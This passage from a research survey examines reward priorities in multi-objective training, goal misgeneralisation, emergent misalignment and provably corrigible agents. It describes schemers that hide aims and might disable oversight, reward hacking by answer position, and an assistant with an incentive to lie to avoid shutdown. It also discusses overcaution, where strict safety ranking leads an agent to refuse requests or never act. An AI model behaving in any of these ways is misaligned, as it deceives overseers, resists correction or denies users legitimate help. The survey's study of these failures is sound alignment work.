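With the plain sum, both methods left the model less accurate than before training. Qwen3-4B lost more, falling from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO. The training curves for a smaller model show how this can happen. Its correctness fell as it learned to meet the length limit, which took about 100 steps. GDPO later recovered more of the loss than GRPO.

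The gate made this early drop much smaller, and GDPO with the gate was the only method in the table to beat the original model. Part of the gain probably comes from allowing more long answers. On four other mathematics benchmarks, adding the gate changed accuracy by less than two percentage points with either method.

Changing the weight was a less reliable way to set priorities. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. They suggest that a model optimises the easier reward first, almost regardless of its weight. With the gate in place, lowering the weight had a steadier effect.

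Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO may prevent a model from learning a secondary objective at all. In a tool-calling test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unstable training. Another possible cause is that, without the division, the model had little incentive to learn the format while the larger correctness reward was still varying.

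Later work supports normalising rewards separately when their scales are very different. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward for agreement among answers with one for the model's confidence. Adding them before normalising made the confidence reward dominate the gradient by about a factor of ten, and accuracy fell.

Other researchers object that GDPO doesn't enforce a priority. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiving agents, criticises it for treating safety as just one of five rewards. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) call it "advantage priority inversion" when a secondary reward overturns the primary one, as in the four-answer example. They also object to gates because they discard useful differences among failed answers. Their alternative combines the two advantages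 asymmetrically, and they report that it gave the best results on the primary objective across several models and tasks.

### Why shared parameters matter

A language model uses the same parameters for all questions. Brevity learned on easy questions can therefore spread to hard ones that need longer reasoning, even if every comparison follows the priority order.

Suppose 60% of training questions are easy enough that short and long answers are always correct, while only long answers are correct on the other 40%. Suppose also that a single parameter sets the chance of a short answer to every question. On average, GRPO pushes towards brevity on an easy question exactly as strongly as it pushes away from brevity on a hard one. Because easy questions are more common, the model learns to answer everything briefly, and its accuracy falls to 60%. If the model could set its length separately for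 each question, it would learn to be brief only on the easy ones.

This happens at any positive weight, again ignoring the tiny constant, even though the gate never rewards a wrong answer more than a correct one. Without the division, training would favor short answers only if w were above 2/3, because always answering briefly earns 0.6(1 + w) and always answering at length earns 1.

Real models can partly tell easy questions from hard ones, so the effect should be weaker in them. Still, the more successful of Lee and colleagues' two gated runs fits this pattern. Its accuracy fell by only 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, but by 22.1 points on the harder OlympiadBench, from 55.3% to 33.2%, as its answers became half as long.

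Normalising each reward separately doesn't solve this problem. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of weighting because it combines the rewards before updating the policy, and that conflicting rewards can still pull the parameters in opposite directions.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a separate teacher model for each objective. It checks each answer against the objectives in order of priority, and the first objective the answer falls short on determines which teacher corrects it. A projection then limits corrections that conflict with a higher-priority teacher. The method applies the ranking to one answer at a time, and the paper describes it as a local heuristic that may not find the best policy under the ranking.

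## Which goal does a system learn when several goals earn the same training reward?

If two goals lead a system to take the same actions throughout training, they earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one the system learns. Other factors break the tie, such as which goal is easier to learn or closer to what the system already knew. The designer may not find out which goal the system learned until conditions change and the two goals lead to different actions.

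Suppose every parcel in the delivery robot's training is for Anna, who has the last office on the corridor. The goals "take the parcel to Anna" and "take the parcel to the last office" then produce identical trips. If Anna moves, a robot that learned the second goal navigates as well as before but leaves her parcel in the wrong room. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. If the robot instead bumped into walls in the new layout, that would be a failure of capability. "Goal" here means the reward function that the system behaves as if it were maximising, though a trained network need not store such a function.

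### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but the researchers put it in random places for the tests. The agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

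They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, which was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of its goal, because an agent that ignores the coin often hits it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even their agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the visible coin slightly less often than the invisible one, so they may not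 have ignored it completely.

"Move right" was only one of several goals that fitted the training levels. In a single training run, the agent's actor (its policy network) and its critic learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, past the place the critic valued most.

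### Equal test scores, different models

The same problem arises in ordinary prediction. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data like the training data. One example is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference. Both β = 1.1 with D = 1 day and β = 0.15 with D = 20 days give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. But at the epidemic's peak, the model predicts that about 0.4% of the population is infectious with the first pair of values and about 30% with the second.

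D'Amour and colleagues then trained groups of larger models. The models within each group differed only in their random seeds, which set things like the starting weights. They compared each group's results on the usual test with its results on a test of another property that matters in practice.

| Models | Usual test | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% accuracy on pixelated images, standard deviation 2.4 points |
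| 100 language models judging sentence similarity | Correlation with human scores of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics of 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 language models resolving pronouns | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation with gender statistics of 0.26 to 0.51 |

The gender figures compare the share of women in each profession with how strongly a model associates that profession with women. Some models relied on the stereotype far more than others, although this difference did not show in their usual scores. Ten models for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training.

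In CoinRun, the agents learned the wrong goal consistently across random seeds. D'Amour's group found differences between seeds, which they take as evidence that the training data left the choice open, because data that favoured a bad rule should have given all the models the same defect. A tie can produce either pattern, since a strong bias in the training method leads to the same result every time and a weak one leaves more to chance.

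### How many distinguishing examples are enough?

A small linear model helps explain why a few random coins work and why very few may not. The model predicts reward from two inputs, a coin signal of 1 and a wall signal of 2. They always appear together in training, with a reward of 1, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit. Gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest solution, (0.2, 0.4), so the wall accounts for 0.8 of the predicted reward and the coin for 0.2.

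Now suppose that a share α of the examples show only a coin or only a wall, in equal numbers, with a reward of 1 for the coin and 0 for the wall. Only the weights (1, 0) fit every example, so the tie disappears for any α above zero. But gradient descent approaches these weights slowly when such examples are rare. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, it needs about 220 steps to cover half the distance from (0.2, 0.4) to (1, 0) when α is 2%, and about 43,000 when α is 0.01%.

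In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general result about such near-ties. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal falls more than C below the best intended return. In all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use, with returns between 0 and 1. If training only gets within ε of the best average return, and α ≤ ε, then some policy it could produce pursues the substitute goal in use and loses more than βC there. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a loss of at most 0.01 in training becomes a loss of more than 0.9 in use. The theorem does not prove that training will find such a policy.

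One proposed remedy is to change the primary objective to minimax regret. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between its return and the best return possible there. During training, an adversary chooses levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on them. A policy that ignores the intended goal has high regret in levels where that goal requires different behavior, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. If training gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the policy's return under the intended goal is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels.

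Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the methods in three grid-world games. When levels were drawn at random from a fixed mixture, agents in two of the games learned the intended goal reliably only once about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third game, the threshold was about 1%. The strongest adversary succeeded in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 0.001%. However, it required the best possible return in every level, which designers rarely know. When it estimated this return from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in one game.

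The adversary can also choose only levels it can find or construct, so the tie remains if none of them distinguishes between the goals. The method depends on the reward being correct in the unusual levels that do distinguish between them, where designers are most likely to have made mistakes.

### Tests on language models

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models whose choice between policies is easy to observe. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions under two names. As Alice, the model answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and as Bob it does the opposite. After fine-tuning, it used each name about half the time.

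The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on questions labelled B had the reverse effect.

In this training, Alice ties with a policy that answers every question, which would earn the same reward. Bob doesn't tie with Alice, because Bob refuses every question. The original Gemma model answered these questions with 65.1% accuracy, but fine-tuning had probably made that behaviour too rare for reinforcement learning to bring it back.

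A theorem in the paper supports this explanation. It treats the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies and trains the weights with exact gradients. The weights then behave like the route probabilities in the delivery robot's softmax policy, so a small initial advantage for one of the tied policies can determine which goal the system learns.

Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their models are artificial and may not resemble failures that arise naturally. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment closer to CoinRun, in which language models are trained on questions whose correct answer is always option A. Every reward is correct, but the models learn to choose answers by position.

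### What might break the tie?

Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn goals that are easier than the intended one because those goals depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In another of their games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, half of which were useless. Collecting keys may have been the easier goal to learn because agents find keys more often than they open chests.

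It is harder to predict which goal will be easier to learn. Langosco's group also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour more than shape. Researchers can't explain this result by saying colour was easier to learn unless they can measure ease separately from what the agent learned.

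A system may also learn the simplest goal that fits its training. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a simple logical rule and a more complex one. GPT-4 followed the simple rule on a new case where the two disagreed, although it could use the complex rule when only that one fitted. But these examples were in the prompt, so the result is about how a trained model interprets a task, not which goal it learns in training.

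A preference for simple rules doesn't always determine which rule a model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models to form English questions, using data that fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and a rule based on word order. It repeated the training with 80 random seeds. In one setting, most six-layer models followed the grammatical rule on every test sentence, but some always followed the word-order rule. Most three-layer models mixed the two rules and scored around 70% on the test sentences.

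For language models, pretraining is a third possible tie-breaker. Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations too. "Give bad medical advice" and "be harmful in general" both fit the fine-tuning data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that surveyed experts did not predict that models would learn the general version.

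Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn the narrow version if training includes an extra KL penalty. The general version was more robust to small changes and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. It also had a lower training loss, so the two were not exactly tied, and ordinary training already somewhat favored the general one.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports further signs of pretraining's influence. A model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The researchers also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case of a model that fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

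Superficial details can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The fourth candidate is speed of computation, which is supported mainly by argument. If two goals lead to the same actions but one requires less reasoning, a system with that goal could spend the saved effort on the task and earn slightly more reward. This would favour "take it to the last office" over "find out where Anna is". It could also count against a system that spends effort hiding its real aims.

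### Does the number of possible goals matter?

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines models that hide their aims and behave well in training so as to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate such behaviour. A model whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples both have a reason to earn high reward now and pursue their goal later. The counting argument is that training is likely to produce a model that schemes in this way, because many more of these goals than intended ones are consistent with high reward.

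The number of goals that fit the training reward doesn't determine how likely training is to produce each one. For example, the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 has infinitely many solutions, yet gradient descent from zero always reaches the same one. Defenders of the argument therefore need some reason to think that training reaches the various goals with roughly equal probability. They don't need one for a more cautious version, which is that if many goals fit and nobody knows which of them training favours, a designer has little basis for confidence that the system learned the intended one.

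The goals may also not tie exactly. Carlsmith points out that a scheming model has to work out that it should behave well for now and keep checking whether it is time to stop. A model that wants to do the task can skip this reasoning, which matters more if training leaves little capacity for unnecessary work. He thinks the goals may differ only slightly in simplicity, so simplicity may have little effect on which one the model learns.

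Carlsmith also doubts that a model could keep its goal unchanged by performing well. Once a model performs well to serve some later aim, the content of that aim no longer affects its reward, so further training could turn a paperclip goal into a staple goal. A paperclip model that foresaw this would have less reason to cooperate. Goals and abilities may also not be separate parts of a model. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money to give away at the end, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. The altruist might come to love bricks and lose interest in giving.

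In 2025 Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a "behavioural selection model", which looks at which motives cause a system to act in ways that training reinforces. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, describes three kinds of motive that fit equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
- Schemers want influence after training as a means to some other long-term goal.
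- Kludges are collections of narrower habits that happened to earn reward, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the known tests.

All three lead to the same behaviour in training, including exploiting errors in the reward, but they could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. A schemer might try to disable human oversight, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar plan competently. An honest system would refuse to exploit the errors and so earn less reward. If the reward has such errors, the intended goal may therefore not be among the tied goals.

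This model narrows the range of possible goals but doesn't determine which one a system learns. The follow-up also acknowledges that it leaves out how a system's own reflection might change its motives, which could be the main influence.

### Can a secondary objective separate the goals?

A secondary objective that scores only the system's behaviour in training can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour there. Even if the delivery robot's designer ranks damage second, noise third and speed fourth, "take it to Anna" and "take it to the last office" score the same on all of them as long as Anna has the last office.

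The designer can break the tie by adding situations in which the goals lead to different actions. In CoinRun, placing the coin in random positions does this. For language models, the penalty that keeps misalignment narrow does it with examples from other domains, which it needs to distinguish narrow misalignment from general misalignment. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier account of the work by Soligo's group, describes the penalty as preserving the model's behaviour in those domains. The resulting models give bad medical advice but answer general questions normally.

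Researchers have also used this approach to prevent unwanted generalisation, with mixed results. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods that use a small amount of data showing the desired behaviour. A KL penalty on that data worked better than more sophisticated methods, while mixing the data into training was not enough. Better alignment consistently came with somewhat weaker learning of the main task. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compared four methods and got the best overall results by mixing in extra examples. It selected them by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict the text, which may explain the better result, since those examples are the most likely to separate the two.

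The designer can also describe the intended rule in words. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) does this for mathematical examples that fit several rules, and uses the description as an additional training signal. This requires the designer to know the intended rule and to notice that the examples also fit other rules.

Designers can't list every possible substitute goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) therefore proposes training on a family of surrogate objectives, each with its own data and an acceptable level of loss, and holding some out for testing. A system that learned the wrong goal may fail one of the held-out objectives. But if Anna has the last office in all the training and test data, the robot will pass every test even if it learned the wrong goal.

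A penalty on the system itself, such as on the size of its weights or the amount of computation it uses, can distinguish between goals that produce identical behaviour in training, but it may not favour the intended one. In the linear model, the smallest weights that fit the training data make the output depend mostly on the wall, because the wall's signal is stronger. If the coin's signal were 2 and the wall's were 1, the same penalty would make the output depend mostly on the coin. Similarly, a penalty on computation would discourage a system from reasoning about how to gain power later, but it would also discourage the delivery robot from looking up Anna's office before each trip.

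## Does ranking safety first make a system safe?

Ranking safety first stops a system from trading safety, as its designer measures it, for better performance on its task. If the measure is wrong, no lower-ranked objective can correct it. If doing nothing gets the best safety score, the system may never do its task. Some designers avoid this by ranking the task first and using side effects only to choose among nearly optimal ways of doing it.

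### The task first, side effects second

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, apply this order to side effects that the designer did not anticipate. Their later article, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), gives the example of a robot that pushes a box to a goal as quickly as possible. The robot's model leaves out a rug along the way, so the robot pushes the box across the rug and dirties it.

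The robot first collects feedback, for example from a person who approves or rejects individual actions. It learns from this feedback to predict a penalty for each action in each state. It then replans to minimize the total penalty while keeping its travel time within an allowed slack of the best possible time.

The method finds how much slack the robot needs by solving the task twice, once normally and once without any action that has a side effect. If the fastest path takes 20 steps and the fastest clean path (one without side effects) takes 23, the slack is 3. If no clean path exists, the user must choose the slack. But the planner in the article uses Wray and colleagues' per-decision limits. With a discount factor of 0.95, a slack of 3 could let each decision lose only 0.15 steps, so the planner might still reject the clean path.

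The team tested the method on simulated box pushing and on driving past puddles, where splashing a pedestrian counted as a severe side effect. Corrections from a person reduced side effects with the least feedback. Random questions about individual actions also worked well after about 500 answers. In both tests, a slack of 15% of the task's expected cost was typically enough to avoid side effects completely.

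A weighted sum did poorly with learned penalties but sometimes came close to the best possible result with the true ones. Much of its trouble therefore came from errors in the penalties rather than from weighting itself. The ranked method also depends on what the robot can observe. When the researchers removed the floor surface from the robot's description of its state, the robot could no longer learn to avoid rugs reliably.

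Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. Because the task ranks first, the robot accepts any harm it could avoid only by giving up more task performance than the slack allows. That may be reasonable for a dirty rug but not for an injured person. If the rug covers the whole floor, no policy can avoid it, and the researchers suggest that a person change the environment, for example by removing the rug. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) extend the ranked approach to several agents whose actions cause side effects together. In two simulated domains, agents that coordinated did better than those that did not.

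### Limiting impact before doing the task

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) give the agent a separate objective for its impact on the environment. They measure impact by changes in a potential computed directly from the state the agent observes, so the designer needn't list every side effect. Ignoring discounting, a robot that moves a chair out of its way could cancel the penalty by putting it back.

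Experiments have compared several lexicographic rules for combining impact with the task. One rule first keeps impact within a threshold and then maximises task reward. Agents that used thresholds could learn to balance the two objectives, but they sometimes stopped doing anything useful during training when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high. Noisy value estimates also caused problems for these rules, since a small error can change which actions pass the threshold.

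Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, warn that an agent with many cautious objectives may never act. They call this decision paralysis and suggest that it could be a good time to ask a person for help. They also propose a softer alternative to ranking, in which losses count for more than gains. One version gives a change of x in an objective the value

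ln(1 + x) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

and adds up the values. A safety loss of 0.1 then needs a task gain of only about 0.11 to offset it, but a loss of 3 needs a gain of about 190 million. The rule treats small losses almost like an equally weighted sum and large losses almost like a strict priority.

Smith and colleagues report that, in a test problem about carrying breakable bottles, an agent learned faster when it could trade safety losses against task gains than when it had a safety threshold. Across four tasks, the trade-off version learned faster on three and reached the same final performance. But the result depends on the units. If the designer divides the safety scale by ten, a loss of 3 becomes 0.3, and a modest task gain can offset it. Smith and colleagues say that how to set these scales is an unsolved problem.

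### Five components for an agent that accepts shutdown

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks four safety components above the task. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Following a 2015 paper by Soares and others, Nayebi requires the agent to shut down when asked, leave the off switch alone, avoid causing its own shutdown, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its task.

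An assistant and a person play a game in which neither can see everything. In each round the assistant can act without permission, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or shut the assistant off. The assistant can also send messages, which might influence the person's decision.

| Priority | Component | Score in each round |
|---|---|---|
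| 1 | Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in the expected values of some auxiliary measures |
| 5 | Task | A bounded score, from −B to B |

The auxiliary measures might include whether the power supply still works. The list has no separate component for keeping people alive, which is odd because people must be alive to press the switch. A designer could add survival as an auxiliary measure, but it would then rank below truthfulness. Putting it in the second component, beside switch access, would rank it higher.

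Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the assistant actually maximises a weighted sum of the five scores. If the weights are α₁ to α₅, in decreasing order, they must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

The paper requires only that c lie between −1 and 0. If c is the mildest non-zero score for impact, the last condition ensures that even that much impact lowers the total reward by more than the task can raise it. With B = 1 and c = −0.1, weights of 250, 120, 110, 100 and 1 satisfy all three conditions.

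Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth, preserves access to the switch and has no measured impact. The usual worry that lower-ranked objectives will have no effect is weaker here, because all policies that wait get exactly the same deference score, and all truthful policies get the same truthfulness score.

But switch access can change by any amount, so a finite weight doesn't fully protect it. Suppose the assistant can choose which action to propose, and one action lowers the chance that the switch works by half a percentage point without affecting the auxiliary measures. With the weights above, this lowers the score by 0.6 points, while a better task result can raise it by as much as 2. The action can therefore get the highest weighted sum, even though a strict order would rule it out.

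The low-impact component can also be too restrictive. If carrying a parcel unavoidably changes the auxiliary measures by an average of 0.1, a delivery robot with these weights would lose 10 points and gain at most 2 by carrying it, so it would propose standing still instead.

Nayebi argues that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where shutdown earns 0, some catastrophes earn a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward to receive a large constant amount forever. But adding the five components of Nayebi's proposal also produces a single number. The proposal differs from an ordinary task reward because it explicitly rewards the agent for waiting, preserving the switch and telling the truth, and because its scores can depend on messages and beliefs. Keeping the components separate is still useful in practice because people can inspect each score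 and change how the scores are combined while the system runs, as a reader of Smith and colleagues' essay points out in a comment.

### Errors in the safety components

In practice, the assistant has to learn the five scores, and its planning may be imperfect. Nayebi allows for both. With exact scores, a breach of a safety rule costs at least some margin Δ. If the assistant's expected score is within ε of the best possible, it can therefore commit that breach with probability at most ε/Δ. With the weights above, the margins are 178 for failing to wait, 118 for lying and 8 for having an impact. Adding the three probabilities gives a total of at most

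ε (1/178 + 1/118 + 1/8) ≈ 0.14ε

Nayebi defines ε as the planning error plus four times the largest error in the combined score. Suppose planning is perfect and each learned component is wrong by at most 0.001. Once the components are weighted, the combined score can be wrong by up to 0.58, so the probability of a breach could be as high as 32%. Reducing the maximum error per component to 0.0001 lowers this bound to about 3%.

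These limits apply to the largest error in any possible history, which is much harder to control than the average error. According to the abstract, the components are learned to a small mean-squared error, but such a component can still be badly wrong in rare cases. If the deference score is off by 1 in one history out of a million and exact in the rest, its mean-squared error is only 0.000001, but the combined score for that one history is off by 250. An assistant searching for high scores might seek out that history.

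The paper is theoretical, but it suggests signals developers could use for each component in a language model. The truthfulness signal could come from checking statements against retrieved documents, and the task score from ordinary human feedback. Each signal would have errors, so under this proposal much of the safety problem becomes measuring deference, switch access, truth and impact accurately.

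Even perfect deference doesn't make an assistant useful, because a person might approve harmful actions. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor a positive expected benefit implies the other. The guarantee of benefit in a single round assumes that the person shuts the assistant down whenever its action would be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown has a non-negative expected value.

### Why many rounds are harder

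Over many rounds, a breach now can raise the assistant's score later. Suppose shutdown stops the assistant from earning more points for deference. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a long run of future deference can be worth up to 99α₁, while a lie now lowers the score by only 2α₃. If the lie would persuade someone not to press the switch, the assistant may gain by telling it, so the component meant to ensure obedience gives the assistant a reason to avoid shutdown.

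Nayebi's multi-round theorem handles this by requiring every margin to be larger than

2Mγ / (1 − γ)

where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. As printed, this condition can hold only if γ is below 1/11. To see why, let m be the smallest margin. The margin for impact is less than α₄, so α₂, α₃ and α₄ are all greater than m. The margin for failing to wait, which is 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, must be at least m, so α₁ is greater than 2m. M is therefore greater than 5m, and the condition fails unless 2γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/5.

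An agent with a discount factor of 1/11 values a reward in the next round at only 9% of the same reward now, which is far too short-sighted for most tasks. Nayebi suggests increasing the gaps between weights as γ approaches 1, but larger weights also increase M, so the limit stays at 1/11. A designer could instead judge the four safety components one round at a time and apply long-term planning only to the task. That would remove the incentive to lie now to earn deference points later, but the theorem applies to the discounted sum of all five components.

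The bound on the probability of a breach also grows quickly with the number of rounds. Discounting gives a late breach very little weight when the assistant evaluates a plan at the start, so even a nearly optimal plan may include one. With γ = 0.09, going from one round to ten multiplies the bound by about 2.8 billion.

Two further guarantees are weak for similar ranges of values. Nayebi represents the gradual loss of human control as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete loss. If the assistant never breaches a safety rule, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of this number ever exceeding 0.9 in ten rounds is at most 96%. The guarantee of a net benefit allows no errors even if the task score in every safe round equals its maximum, B.

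The paper also considers an attacker who changes the assistant's code. No program can decide, for every possible assistant and environment, whether a breach will ever occur, because such a program could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is the unsolvable halting problem. Nayebi therefore proposes checking repeatedly over a limited number of steps.

### What a strict priority gains and loses

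The main argument for putting safety first is that no amount of task reward can then outweigh a safety breach, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. A designer who uses a finite penalty can prevent this by capping the task reward, as Nayebi does, but the cap must cover the robot's whole working life, not just one trip.

An agent that strictly ranks safety first can still pursue its task. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent in one state gives up a high reward to take a safer path. In another state, both available paths are equally safe, so it takes the one with more reward. Their Safety First axiom justifies this behaviour if disaster is worse than any loss of reward and the first objective correctly measures the risk of disaster.

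Measuring an agent's side effects correctly is difficult. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that some penalties for side effects give an agent a reason to prevent all irreversible changes, including those that other agents make. A household robot with such a penalty might stop someone from cracking an egg. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traces several remaining problems with these penalties to basic design decisions. One is the choice of baseline, the state of the world against which the agent measures its impact. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, even a beneficial change can count as a side effect.

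An error in the safety measure does more damage when safety is ranked first than when it is one term in a weighted sum. Suppose the delivery robot's safety measure wrongly treats a parcel outside an office as a small obstruction. With a modest penalty for obstructions, the robot still delivers because each delivery is worth more than the penalty. If safety comes first, it never delivers, however urgent the parcel is. Strict priority prevents the task reward from outweighing any measured breach, whether or not the breach is real.

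Even an accurate safety measure can favour doing nothing. If every trip carries some risk, the robot may stay at the depot, like the earlier navigation agent that avoided unsafe squares but never reached its goal. Adding safety objectives doesn't necessarily help. Smith and colleagues note that each new objective makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict, and that conflicts between objectives could give the agent an incentive to change or remove some of them.

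### Priorities written in words

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their language models should behave, including what should take priority in a conflict. A lexicographic planner compares safety scores before helpfulness scores, but a language model generates text using trained parameters, and this process need not include a separate step that makes that comparison.

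Developers can use a written ranking to produce example answers or to guide the people and models that grade answers. Training then makes answers that fit the ranking more likely. Nayebi criticises such methods, including Constitutional AI, which trains models with feedback based on written principles. They merge all the principles into one learned score, so nothing guarantees that accepting shutdown will outweigh task performance when the two conflict. Separate scores would make the priority easier to enforce during training, but the trained model could still fail to follow it in a new situation.

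The training examples matter as much as the wording of the rule. If the safe answer is also the most helpful one in every example, a model that puts safety first gets the same reward as one that puts helpfulness first. When safety and helpfulness conflict, the safety-first model gets more reward, but only if the graders apply the written order correctly.

The document must also make clear whether the priority is strict. Under a strict order, a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk would justify refusing any request, however valuable. That refusal would be a mistake if the model is meant to weigh considerations, with safety usually counting for more. To test which rule a model follows, a tester can keep the safety risk fixed and gradually increase the benefit of taking it. Only a model that weighs the two should eventually change its answer. If the answer never changes, the tester still can't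 be sure that the order is strict, because a larger benefit might have changed it.
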